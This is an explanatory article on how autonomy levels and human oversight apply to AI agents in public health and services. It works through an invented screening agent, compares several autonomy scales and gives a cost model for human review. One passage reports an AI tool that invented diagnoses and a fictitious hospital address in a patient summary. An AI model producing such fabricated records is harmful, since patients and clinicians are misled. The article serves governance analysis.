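# Levels of autonomy for agentic AI in population health and public services

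## What changes when an AI system acts instead of presenting results?

Agentic AI systems, or agents, pursue a goal over several steps and use tools, such as databases, email and booking software, to act on other systems or on people. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) describes an agent as taking in information, keeping track of where a task stands, and choosing and carrying out actions through other software, within permissions that somebody has assigned to it. The agency notes that traditional machine-learning systems typically stop at predictions or recommendations. Such a system might show a risk score on a screen, for example, and a person would decide what to do about it.

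*Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026 by an OECD working group of government officials, describes a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step. The officials expect real value for public services, but they also think that capabilities are growing faster than the arrangements for governing them. *De copiloto a compañero de trabajo*, an article in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior about a separate OECD study, illustrates the shift with a chatbot that can explain how to update a database and an agent that can update it if given access and permission.

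Usage of the terms "AI agent" and "agentic AI" varies. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a single system and reserves "agentic AI" for several agents that work together over long periods. The distinction matters little to a person affected by a system's mistake, such as an incorrect letter, so here both terms cover any AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools.

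Population health work aims to improve the health of a whole group through measures such as screening, vaccination, outreach and disease surveillance. *What is a population health approach?*, from the English health think tank The King's Fund, also includes action on housing and income, and makes reducing inequality part of the definition. Much of the daily work starts with staff searching data for people at risk so they can approach them before they fall ill. NHS England, which leads England's National Health Service (NHS), describes this as a move from a reactive system to a proactive one. Public services are the wider category of things governments provide or pay for, including health care, benefits, licences and courts.

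All of these rely on systems of record, which are authoritative databases such as patient health records or benefits files. The Washington State Office of Financial Management's glossary entry *System of Record (SOR)* allows only one such system for any given piece of information, so staff and other software take what it contains as true.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. The Digital Transformation Agency also defines a human out of the loop, where the system decides without human interaction, and its background material pairs this with periodic audits. But its *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires Australian agencies to keep a human in or on the loop and to make a person accountable for what their agents do.

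### An invented example: bowel cancer screening

Suppose a county health department in the United States runs clinics and uses an agent to find people who are overdue for bowel cancer screening. US guidelines recommend screening from age 45 to 75, for example with a yearly home stool test or, much less often, a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel). The county and its agent are invented, but most of the errors described below are real, and most happened without any AI.

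At first the agent only searches the records for people with no recent test and gives their names to a nurse. Lists like this contain many mistakes. *Screening for Success* (Rogers, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,061 patients at an Alabama health centre whose records showed no screening in the past year. It excluded 191 who had died, had moved away, were too unwell or came only for psychiatric care. Another 243 were up to date, but the evidence was missing from the record or badly filed. Together, these two groups made up about a fifth of the list, though the paper's later totals don't reconcile.

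A smaller and older study gives a better idea of what a professional reader adds. In *A multilevel intervention to promote colorectal cancer screening*, a pilot from 2009, an investigator read the records of 196 patients at one health centre who appeared unscreened and found that only 93 met the study's criteria. The patients' own doctors then ruled out 38 of the 93 as unsuitable for a phone call, most often because the patient had a long history of refusing, which left 55. Records may be better connected now, and one health centre is limited evidence, but a database search can easily miss repeated refusals that a doctor knows about.

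If the nurse reads carefully, a wrong name on the list only wastes some time, but a missing name is harder to notice. Dalton (2025), a British health minister, told Parliament that around 5,261 people in England had not been invited to one or more screening programmes, including bowel cancer screening, because of a fault that dated back to 2008. Around 10 of them may have died of a relevant cancer. According to NHS North East London's *Action Required* (2025), the screening systems accepted only completed registrations with a family doctor, while other NHS programmes needed only the first step of registration. The patients' other care therefore continued as normal, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS Patient Screening Invitations* (2025) acknowledged that nobody told them about the error. It was discovered in 2024, after a few people reported that they had not been invited.

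Next the agent drafts a letter to each person on the list. A language model can write a fluent letter that contains a false statement, for instance that the patient's doctor recommended the test. Unlike an error in a fixed template, the false statement can differ from one letter to the next. No letters have been sent yet. The nurse is still the only person who can notice a mistake, and now has to check the letters as well as the names.

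The department then connects the agent to its mailing service, and the nurse approves each batch before it goes out. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests this arrangement, known as a human in the loop, for mass notifications, payments and entitlements. Any mistake the nurse misses now reaches somebody. A widow opens an invitation addressed to her late husband, or a patient in treatment for bowel cancer gets a reminder to have a check-up. A letter sent to an old address may disclose private information to whoever lives there now. Recipients can often spot mistakes because they know their own history, but only after the letter has been sent.

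A reviewer can notice an AI system's error and still approve it by mistake. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported on a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening. An AI tool called Annie had produced a summary for his doctor's practice that listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, and placed the hospital at "456 Care Road" in "Health City". He had actually had tonsillitis. An NHS representative said that the staff member who reviewed the summary spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. That entry apparently led to the invitation. The patient and a nurse discovered the error the next day, at a blood test he had already booked. Another NHS worker told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might never have known.

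After some months, the department lets the agent send letters on its own while the nurse watches a dashboard, which puts the human "on the loop". The list may be as accurate as before, but nobody reads it before the letters go out. The nurse sees only totals and cannot tell from them whether 400 letters in a week went to the right people. Recipients are the most likely to notice an error, but their phone calls arrive days later, perhaps after the next batch has gone. Although the department can then stop the agent, it cannot recall letters already sent.

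Health services already send letters automatically. Around 15 million people a year get an NHS screening invitation, according to NHS England (2025), and the bowel programme sends a home test every two years to people aged 54 to 74. Staff could not plausibly approve each one at that volume, but they can read and test the programmes' fixed rules on age and interval in advance. The county's agent decides whom to write to, when, and in what words, based on whatever it finds in the records. A month of good letters from the agent is therefore weaker evidence that the next month's will be good than it would be for a programme with fixed rules.

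Finally, the agent books appointments and updates the health record itself. A wrong booking takes a slot from somebody else, and if the patient never hears of it, the record may show a missed appointment. Screening services already produce such false entries. *Diabetic eye screening*, a British government collection of incidents, describes patients who attended but were recorded as absent because a laptop holding their images did not synchronise with the server for three months.

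A wrong entry can do lasting damage because next year's list comes from the same record. If the agent marks someone who never took the test as up to date, that person drops off the list. They get no letter that might prompt them to call, and the nurse sees no name to query. Similar errors went unnoticed for years in Scotland. NHS inform's *Cervical screening incident* describes women who had their womb removed but not their cervix. They still needed cervical screening, but errors in their records, including incorrect exclusion codes, stopped their invitations. An audit in 2020-21 found that two wrongly excluded women had developed cancer, according to Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Review of processes, systems and governance for exclusions*. The Herald reported that around 430 women were affected over 24 years and that one had died. The error surfaced because the NHS in Scotland reviews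 the screening records of people with cervical cancer each year. This check compares the record with outside evidence, but it can only work after someone has fallen ill.

The agent's autonomy and agency both increase over the course of the example. Its autonomy level is how much it does without a person's involvement, and several formal scales exist for measuring this. That level rises when the department stops requiring approval of letters, because the nurse's role shrinks while the agent's tools stay the same. Its agency, meaning what it can see and change, grows when the department gives it access to the appointment book and the health record. A department can raise either without the other. It could let the agent post letters freely without letting it alter records, or let it propose changes to records that take effect only when the nurse accepts them.

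In this example, letting the agent write to the record seems more serious than letting it send letters unasked, because a bad entry also removes the means of finding the error. The Digital Transformation Agency says that agencies must confirm their data are fit for the intended level of autonomy before going beyond early design or experiments. A list with a fifth of its names wrong, like the one in Alabama, is usable when a nurse reads it first. It is a doubtful basis for sending letters unasked, and a bad one for closing cases in the record.

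### Why public bodies are a special case

An agent that handles a company's expense claims can make the same kinds of mistake. But dissatisfied users of office software can press for a different product, and customers who leave signal that something is wrong. People who depend on a county clinic or a benefits office often have nowhere else to go, so they need to be able to complain and appeal, and officials need to treat those complaints and appeals as signs of a problem. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) treat government use of AI as a form of delegation and ask whether people can contest the resulting decisions, whether anyone can understand them, and whether the government can reverse the delegation. Reversal probably gets harder with time. If the county's nurses move to other work once the agent takes over the lists, the department loses the people who knew how to read them.

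An agent can also repeat the same error across many cases. In *Beware of Government by AI*, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh argue against a plan by the United Arab Emirates to run half of its government services on agents within two years. They write that a caseworker's mistake hurts one person, while an agent's can affect thousands before anyone notices. This slightly understates the harm older systems can do, since the English registration fault affected 2,253 practices over some sixteen years with no AI involved. Still, an agent that misreads one type of record will probably misread it everywhere, and quickly. Such errors are much easier to trace than separate mistakes by a thousand caseworkers, because a fault with a single cause leaves a pattern that staff can use to search for everyone affected, as NHS England did.

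Unlike most companies, public bodies generally have to give reasons for their decisions, such as refusing a benefit, and somebody has to answer for them. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to explain how their agentic systems reach decisions, and suggests that they keep the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It is unsettled whether this text faithfully reflects how the model reached its result. In the county, a nurse who approved the list can explain why a particular man got no letter, but a nurse who watched a dashboard has to look for the reason in a log, which may not contain it.

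The main argument for letting the agent do more is that delay also harms people. The American Cancer Society's *Colorectal Cancer Drops in Older Adults and Rises in Younger Ones* estimates that the United States will have 158,850 new cases of bowel cancer and 55,230 deaths from it in 2026. Only 65% of adults aged 45 and over are up to date with screening, according to society figures cited in *The CRC screening gap* (Becker's ASC Review).

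Outreach raises the share of people who get screened. *Mailed Outreach and Patient Navigation for Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Coronado, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 5,614 people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, at rural clinics in Oregon. Health plans drew up lists from insurance claims, clinic staff removed anyone who was not due, not suitable or no longer a patient, and vendors posted test kits to the rest. Within six months, 11.8% of people at these clinics had completed screening, against 4.5% at clinics that carried on as usual. The trial did not test a version of the programme without the staff check. But the checking ran from May to September 2021, and staff time is scarce, so a nurse who checks lists has less time to phone patients. In Alabama, Rogers and colleagues phoned patients up to three times each and still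 failed to reach 1,046 of 1,870. Of the 585 they did reach, 319 agreed to a test.

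## How are levels of autonomy defined?

Researchers have used numbered levels to describe how people and machines share control since the 1970s, when the machines were remote-controlled underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a ten-level scale. At the lowest level a person does the whole job, and at the highest the computer does it and decides whether to tell anyone. The middle levels already roughly distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop.

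A single scale works best when a system automates all parts of a job to a similar degree, but few systems do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and rated the automation of each from low to high. In the county's screening programme, the agent gathers and analyses information almost alone from the first day, while the nurse continues to decide and act for months. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, as when the county's nurse moves from reading individual names to monitoring totals.

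The best-known levels of autonomy are probably those for cars. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering association, defines six, from no automation (0) to full automation (5). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted them for AI agents. Their levels range from a system that can act only as the person in charge dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, drew on scales for cars and surgical robots to propose three levels, and found that no current system fully reached the third.

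Later scales mostly took the rising numbers from the driving standard, but two of its lesser-known rules are at least as useful. First, a level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the vehicle, so one car can operate at several levels. Second, a level describes the role the design expects of the driver, so it is not evidence that anyone is paying attention. Someone who uses Level 1 cruise control and ignores the road still has the role of driver.

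### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after what the user does:

- L1, operator: the user plans the work and calls on the agent for particular tasks. The agent may suggest an action but waits for approval before taking it.
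- L2, collaborator: the user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks. The user can edit the agent's work freely and take over at any point.
- L3, consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no means of taking over.
- L4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or reaches a consequential action that requires a sign-off.
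- L5, observer: the agent makes all the decisions. The user can read its logs and switch it off in an emergency, but cannot otherwise affect what it does.

L3 and L4 can look alike in practice. Feng and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The L3 version asks the user what the report should be like, while the L4 version chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it.

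The five versions of this example differ only in when the agent involves its user. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, and a weaker one can run alone on a simple, narrow task. This is a thought experiment, but the basic claim hardly needs a test, since the county raised its agent's level by dropping the nurse's approval, without changing the model. So a vendor's announcement of a better model is not in itself a reason to take the nurse out of the process.

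Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when it is measured. In the evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose, testers first run the agent alone on a set of tasks, and it counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, a user helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. That amount depends heavily on the agent's capability. A weak agent that never stops to ask could therefore get a lower level than a strong one, even though both would act alone once deployed.

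Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed, for instance if it gained a tool that can alter a database. So even this scheme cannot rely on the user's role alone. In the county, giving the agent access to the health record would require a renewal even though the nurse's role stayed the same.

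### What the agent can see and change

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep these five autonomy levels, with some changes, and add a second scale for agency. Each level usually includes the abilities of those below it:

- L1: the agent reasons over text that someone supplies, for example to summarise it.
- L2: it also uses safe local tools, such as a checker that flags missing fields in a form.
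- L3: it reads outside sources, such as databases, but cannot change them.
- L4: it makes changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending entries.
- L5: it makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments, final submissions and updates to authoritative records.

An agent's level of agency depends on the information it can access as well as its tools. An agent that can read a patient's full history has more agency than one that can see only screening dates, provided the history helps with the task.

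L4 and L5 differ in how hard it is to reverse what the agent does. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action. It depends on how the software works and what it takes in practice to undo the action, not on who authorised it. If a letter discloses somebody's diagnosis to the wrong household, a nurse's prior approval does not make it easier for the county to recall. Approval makes such a letter less likely, but the harm is the same if one goes out. To make a mistake reversible, the department has to change the action itself, for example by having the agent save record changes as pending entries. This is called write staging, one of six design tactics in the paper.

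*Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework with examples from trading and credit, mixes impact with autonomy. It scores an agent's potential impact from 1 to 10 and reserves 10 for an agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. If a bank adds a human approver, the agent no longer qualifies for a 10, although a wrong trade would cost just as much. The framework also rates autonomy separately, so it seems to count the same approver twice.

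Rating reversibility is not always easy, even for the people who designed the scale. In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, an agent in a public organisation sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. They rate the email L4 and note that its recipients provide a natural check on errors. But elsewhere in the paper, they use sending a formal notification as an example of what a system with powerful and often irreversible abilities can do. Both ratings may be right, since a colleague can forward a misdirected document, while a formal notice may have legal effects as soon as it arrives. A screening letter to a patient seems closer to the formal notice. If the letter invites a man who has died, his widow can report the mistake, but it will already have upset her.

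Safin and Balta use both scales to describe four example configurations. The "baseline" has little autonomy or agency: an official pastes in a document and copies out a summary. The "supertool" has high agency and low autonomy. It can update a database or send a formal notice, but a person triggers every step. The "autonomous monitor" has high autonomy and low agency. It scans new legislation by itself and posts briefings to a dashboard, but it can't change any records. The "transformative agent" has high levels of both, and might complete an entire contract filing while a person watches.

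They consider the supertool and the monitor workable under strict rules, and the transformative agent the hardest to deploy at present. They reason that people have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent, so its agency has to stay within what the model can handle alone. This is plausible, but they sketched their curves of equally workable combinations without measurements.

The county's agent is close to the transformative agent by the final step. The monitor is a more interesting case for population health. An agent that only reads records can still leave people off a list, as the faulty English screening systems did for years, so calling the monitor safe because it cannot alter a record seems too generous for screening.

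### Permission and capability

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme they developed at the oil company ExxonMobil. It gives every system two ratings: a capability level from C1 to C5 for what it can do, and an Allowed Autonomy Level from A1 to A5 for what the organisation lets it do. The analogy is with staff, who may be fully able to do a task and still need permission. The allowed levels are:

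- A1, "hands on": the agent does a single bounded task when a person calls it.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent gives advice, and people take all the actions.
- A3, "eyes on": the agent carries out a workflow under supervision. Its actions need approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some means of limiting the damage.
- A4, "mind on": people set goals and limits in advance. The agent then acts without approval for each step, and some of its actions may be irreversible.
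- A5, "mind off": people set policies, and the agent makes and carries out decisions within them.

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets the maximum level of autonomy allowed. They then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system. An organisation should never allow more autonomy than it is prepared to answer for.

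Zheng and colleagues describe two systems from the company, each running one level below what it is capable of. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but only gives advice (A2), because its conclusions are hard to check against an independent source and a sizing error cannot be undone once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues expect most real systems to stay between A1 and A3.

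Feng and colleagues had already separated autonomy from capability, so the paper's main addition is a procedure. A health department following it would have to record that its agent is able to send letters without being asked, that it is not allowed to, and why. The procedure leaves the hardest question, whether a risk is acceptable, to the company's existing questionnaires. The examples illustrate the method but do not test it, since the paper gives no error rates and no comparison with systems that went through a different review.

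The capability ceiling fits simple automation poorly. A C1 system, which can only return results when called, may never go above A1. The NHS's fixed-rule invitation programmes do no planning, yet they send millions of letters a year without anyone approving each one. Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but this is hard to reconcile with the ceiling in their table.

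### The screening example on five scales

Two more scales show how far the definitions diverge. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reproduces a four-level OECD scale, in which the system either makes recommendations only ("human support") or acts with a human in, on or out of the loop. *Recursive Governance* has five levels based on how people review the agent's actions. At level 1, a person approves every action. At level 2, actions go ahead after a set time unless somebody intervenes. At level 3, a person reads combined logs daily, at level 4 a person reviews only exceptions, and at level 5 nobody reviews individual actions.

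None of these papers rates a screening agent, so the placements below apply their definitions to the county's five steps. Some steps could reasonably go a level higher or lower.

| What the county's agent does | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Agency (Safin and Balta) | Allowed autonomy (Zheng and colleagues) | Review (*Recursive Governance*) | OECD scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists overdue patients when the nurse asks | L1, operator | L3 | A2 | 1 | Human support |
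| Drafts letters that the nurse edits | L2, collaborator | L3, or L4 if it saves drafts in a shared system | A2 | 1 | Human support |
| Sends each batch after the nurse approves it | L4, approver | L5, or L4 if a letter counts as reversible | A3 | 1 | In the loop |
| Sends letters while the nurse watches a dashboard | L5, observer | L5, or L4 if a letter counts as reversible | A4 | 3 | On the loop |
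| Books appointments and updates the health record | L5, observer | L5 | A4 | 3 | On the loop |

The scales differ most on the third step, where the nurse approves each batch. Feng and colleagues place this step at level 4 of 5, based on how much of the work the agent does before it asks for approval. *Recursive Governance* places it at level 1 of 5, based only on whether a person reviews the action. At level 4 on that second scale, routine letters would go out without review. A contract that caps an agent at "level 4" therefore needs to name the scale.

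At the fifth step, the agent gains the ability to remove people from next year's list, but its autonomy ratings are the same as at the fourth. The agency scale reflects the change only if letters count as reversible. If letters count as L5, a mistaken letter and a false record entry are both rated at the top level, even though the recipient may notice the letter, while the false entry makes the error harder to notice. None of the five scales measures how likely anyone is to discover an error.

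The same label can mean different things in different scales. In Feng and colleagues' scale, an observer can only switch the system off, whereas in Safin and Balta's version of L5 the observer "can intervene". A nurse who can pull single letters out of the queue fits Safin and Balta's definition but no level of Feng and colleagues' scale. That scale therefore has no obvious place for a human on the loop, one of the two arrangements that Australian agencies may use. "Consultant" is level 3 in Feng and colleagues' scale and describes the user, but in another scale, from Morris and colleagues and reproduced by Lassiter and Bent, it is level 2 and describes the AI.

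The table omits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels because they depend largely on what share of the tasks a system can perform independently, which can't be determined from the county example. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also have a separate scale for how an agent affects its surroundings, with effects classed as simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning only through people. A health record is hard to place on this scale because it is neither a simulation nor a physical object, and an agent with write access can change it without any person in between.

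### What a single level leaves out

Giving a whole workflow a single autonomy level can hide its riskiest step. Safin and Balta also describe a tool that matches people to public funding programmes. The applicant checks a profile of their project before the search begins, which puts that stage at L4. But an agent has already turned the programmes' written criteria into executable rules, at L5, without a person approving each rule. If a rule wrongly excludes small charities, every small charity gets the wrong answer, however carefully it checks its profile. Someone who knew only about the applicant's check might think the tool was well supervised.

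A similar gap appears in the county when the agent's work is divided into the four functions from Parasuraman and colleagues. The nurse gives approval just before the agent acts, which is too late to catch a name that went missing while the agent was gathering or analysing information. It would be more informative to rate each step separately, as the driving standard does with a car's features, and to report the highest-risk step instead of an average. Safin and Balta similarly say that performance depends on the weakest step in the chain.

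Sometimes even a single step has no fixed level. In the document-sorting example, the organisation first had an expert confirm every email, and dropped this check as the classifier became more accurate. The agent now sends items on its own when its confidence is high, which Safin and Balta rate L5, and passes the rest to an expert, which they rate L4. The agent's autonomy in practice depends on the confidence threshold the organisation sets and on how many items fall on each side of it, but the level includes neither figure.

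The label "approver" also covers very different levels of scrutiny. A nurse who checks ten letters against the patients' records is an approver, and so is one who releases 400 with a click. The London patient's false diabetes diagnosis passed through human review even though the reviewer noticed the error. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions at L4, and add that an agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Two L4 systems can therefore differ greatly, depending on whether the agent decides when to stop for approval or the workflow makes it stop at a fixed point. This is a serious limitation if an organisation uses levels to set safeguards, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) does. It adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones, although a careless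 approver at L4 may offer little more protection than an observer at L5.

Finally, the scales mostly leave out the people affected by an agent's actions. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in the county means the nurse or the department. The patient who gets the letter has no role at any level, though patients are often the first to spot a mistake. The scales also don't account for the number of patients, so an agent that writes to ten people before anyone looks gets the same rating as one that writes to ten thousand. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that including speed, scale and reversibility could improve their measure of an agent's impact. A department running a screening programme could easily count how many people an agent can reach between two checks and record that number next to the level for each step.

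## What makes a decision safe or unsafe to hand to an agent?

An autonomy level does not show whether an agent is doing too much alone. Letting an agent send letters without being asked may be fine when they give clinic opening times but reckless when they end someone's housing benefit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven task characteristics that bear on how to delegate, including how much a failure would matter, whether anyone can undo the effects and how easily someone can check the result. Public bodies also need to ask whether a decision goes against the person it concerns and how many people a single error can affect.

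### Features of the decision

Severity is how much harm an error can do. In a clinic, a duplicate screening reminder wastes postage, while a repeat prescription for a drug the patient can no longer tolerate may put them in hospital. In a benefits office, errors range from a misspelt name to the loss of someone's rent money. Severity also depends on the person. A payment that arrives two weeks late is a nuisance for a claimant with savings, but another claimant could lose their home because of it. An agent with access only to the benefits file may be unable to tell the two claimants apart.

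An error can be easy to reverse in the system and still have permanent effects. An office can restore a wrongly stopped benefit in minutes and pay the arrears, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. A clinic can rebook a cancelled colonoscopy, although a tumour may have grown by the new date. Whether an action can be reversed depends largely on whether it affects anyone outside the office. Tomašev and colleagues count sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) scores tasks on irreversibility, impact and visibility to outsiders. It rates 12% of the tasks in about 250,000 conversations with an AI assistant as high-stakes.

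An adverse decision refuses, reduces or ends something a person wants or is entitled to. Wrongly ending food assistance may leave a family without enough to eat, while wrongly renewing it mostly costs the agency money, though the family may later be asked to repay it. Benefits agencies therefore have good reason to let agents approve claims more freely than refuse them. This works less well in health care, where a favourable decision can be dangerous, such as giving more opioids to a patient who asks for them.

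Discretion is the room the law leaves an official to weigh circumstances. Checking whether a claimant's known income is below a limit takes only arithmetic, but deciding whether they had a good reason for missing an appointment takes judgement. An extreme case from health care is advance care planning, in which people decide what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores AI agents as stand-ins for patients in these decisions, which it treats as high-risk and highly subjective. An agent's mistake there would be hard even to define, because the right answer depends on the patient's values. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that agents may also take discretion away from officials without anyone having decided that this should happen.

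Some results are much easier to check than others. A benefits officer can recalculate a payment from the formula, but can't tell from a file whether two people who share an address live as a couple. A nurse can compare a "test completed" entry with the laboratory's own record. But checking that an agent's summary of a patient's history leaves nothing important out means reading the whole history, which takes most of the time the summary was meant to save.

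Time pressure can be a reason for or against handing a decision to an agent. If a dangerously abnormal blood result arrives on a Friday evening, waiting until Monday for approval may do more harm than a false alarm. A family whose home has flooded may need an emergency payment the same day. But urgency also leaves less time to notice a mistake, and *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that most oversight rules assume there is time for review, which fast agents remove. One option is to let the agent take only the step that is easy to undo. It could phone the on-call doctor without changing the patient's medication, or pay a small advance without deciding the whole claim.

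The last feature is how many people one error can affect. If an agent misreads one laboratory's result codes, every patient who uses that laboratory may drop off the screening list. If it treats weekly wages as monthly ones, it will misjudge every claimant paid weekly. A decision that looks minor in one case may therefore need close checking when an agent repeats it thousands of times.

Adding these features up into a single score can hide the danger of serious errors. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, ranks 70 government functions by scoring each one's potential for agents and subtracting a score for complexity. Appointment management comes 4th, benefit calculation 12th, public warnings 52nd and eligibility assessment 61st. The gap between calculating a benefit and deciding who is eligible fits the distinction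 between arithmetic and judgement. But the severity and reversibility of errors together make up only one of nine criteria, so a function with dangerous errors can still rank well if it scores well on the rest. The report also finds that half of the functions have medium or high readiness, but this follows from its definition of low readiness as the bottom half of the ranking.

### Risk tiers in health care

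Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, use four risk tiers based on potential harm to patients:

- R0: administrative and operational work, such as scheduling.
- R1: information for patients, such as an explanation of a vaccine.
- R2: support for clinical decisions, such as a suggested diagnosis.
- R3: direct intervention or time-critical action.

They match these tiers with four levels of autonomy and suggest minimum controls for each. The levels are unrelated to ExxonMobil's A1 to A5.

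| Autonomy | What the agent does | Risk tiers | Suggested controls include |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, suggest only | Recommends or summarises, but takes no action in other systems | R0–R2 | A person stays responsible for decisions; claims are traceable to evidence |
| A1, draft for sign-off | Prepares drafts that need explicit approval | R0–R2 | Saved versions; a checklist for high-impact drafts |
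| A2, execute with gates | Takes limited actions that must pass set checks | R1–R3 | Narrow access to tools; human authorisation for high-risk actions |
| A3, autonomous execution | Completes tasks without approval at each step | R2–R3 | Predefined tasks; real-time supervision with an immediate stop |

The table oddly pairs the most autonomy with the highest-risk work and has no entry for autonomous administration, where most departments would presumably start. It makes more sense as a list of precautions than as a list of what agents may do. Elsewhere in the survey, Xu and colleagues report that the systems they reviewed consistently required human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions.

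The tiers also depend too much on the type of work. Xu and colleagues describe the main risks of administrative agents as operational and legal, not clinical. But the English registration fault was also administrative, and it may have caused deaths. A county agent that marks a patient as up to date fits the description of R0 work, but its consequences are closer to those of R2.

There is little evidence yet on whether the suggested controls are enough. Of the 223 studies in the survey, 103 relied mainly on benchmark tests and 38 on simulations. Only six were pilot deployments and another six were prospective studies with real patients.

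### A simple cost model

A rough calculation can show when it is worth having a person approve an agent's action. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *C* the cost of an uncorrected error, *k* the share of errors a reviewer catches, and *r* the cost of review, including delay.

If the agent acts alone, the expected cost per case is *e* × *C*, the error rate times the cost of an error. If it asks first, the department pays *r* for each review and still bears the cost of errors the reviewer misses. If the reviewer catches a share *k* of errors, the expected cost is *r* + *e* × (1 − *k*) × *C*. Review therefore saves money when *e* × *k* × *C* is greater than *r*, that is, when the errors it prevents would cost more than the review.

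Suppose the agent is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, and each review costs $6. Review is then worth its cost when an error costs more than $1,000. If wrongly stopping a benefit costs $5,000, review reduces the expected cost per case from $50 to $26, including the review itself, so the agent needs approval to stop benefits. It can send screening reminders without approval because a mistaken one costs only $20 in postage, phone calls and annoyance.

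If the reviewer is rushed and catches only 10% of errors, the threshold rises to $6,000, and reviewing the $5,000 decision is no longer worthwhile. It costs $51 per case with review, against $50 for letting the agent act alone. Taken literally, the model implies that the reviewer should be removed, but only because the review has become nearly useless. The agent is no safer, since the expected harm from its errors is still $50 per case. A slower review that costs $15 and catches 80% of errors would bring the total down to $25, less than even the total with the original $6 review.

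The department could also have a person decide without the agent. Tomašev and colleagues note that close monitoring of an agent can cost so much in high-consequence work that a human becomes the cheaper choice. If an official's time costs $20 per case and the official is wrong 0.5% of the time, the three options compare as follows:

| Expected cost per case | Stray reminder ($20), reviewer catches 60% | Stopped benefit ($5,000), reviewer catches 60% | Stopped benefit ($5,000), reviewer catches 10% |
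|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | $0.20 | $50 | $50 |
| Agent asks first | $6.08 | $26 | $51 |
| Person decides unaided | $20.10 | $45 | $45 |

When review is weak, the unaided official is the best choice for stopping a benefit, but only if the official is more accurate than the agent. If both are wrong 1% of the time, the official costs $70 per case and is the worst of the three options. So weak review is not always a reason to return work to people, and a department comparing the options needs to measure its officials' mistakes as well as the agent's.

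*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same rule in different notation and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of decision. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, reaches a similar result when false alarms and misses are not equally serious. Suppose that wrongly continuing a benefit payment costs $600 and wrongly stopping it costs $5,000. With the original figures, a $6 review prevents $3.60 of expected harm if the decision is to continue the payment and $30 if it is to stop it. The agent could therefore continue payments on its own but would have to ask for review before stopping one, even if it were equally accurate at both.

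### Where the model breaks down

The catch rate and the cost of review both depend on how much a department asks reviewers to check. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that people can review less well when approval requests are too frequent or hurried. Time spent on one case also delays the others in the queue, according to *Queue & AI* (2026), so *r* includes other people's waiting. Research described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found that people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A department that stops asking nurses to approve harmless reminders may therefore get better checks on the serious cases.

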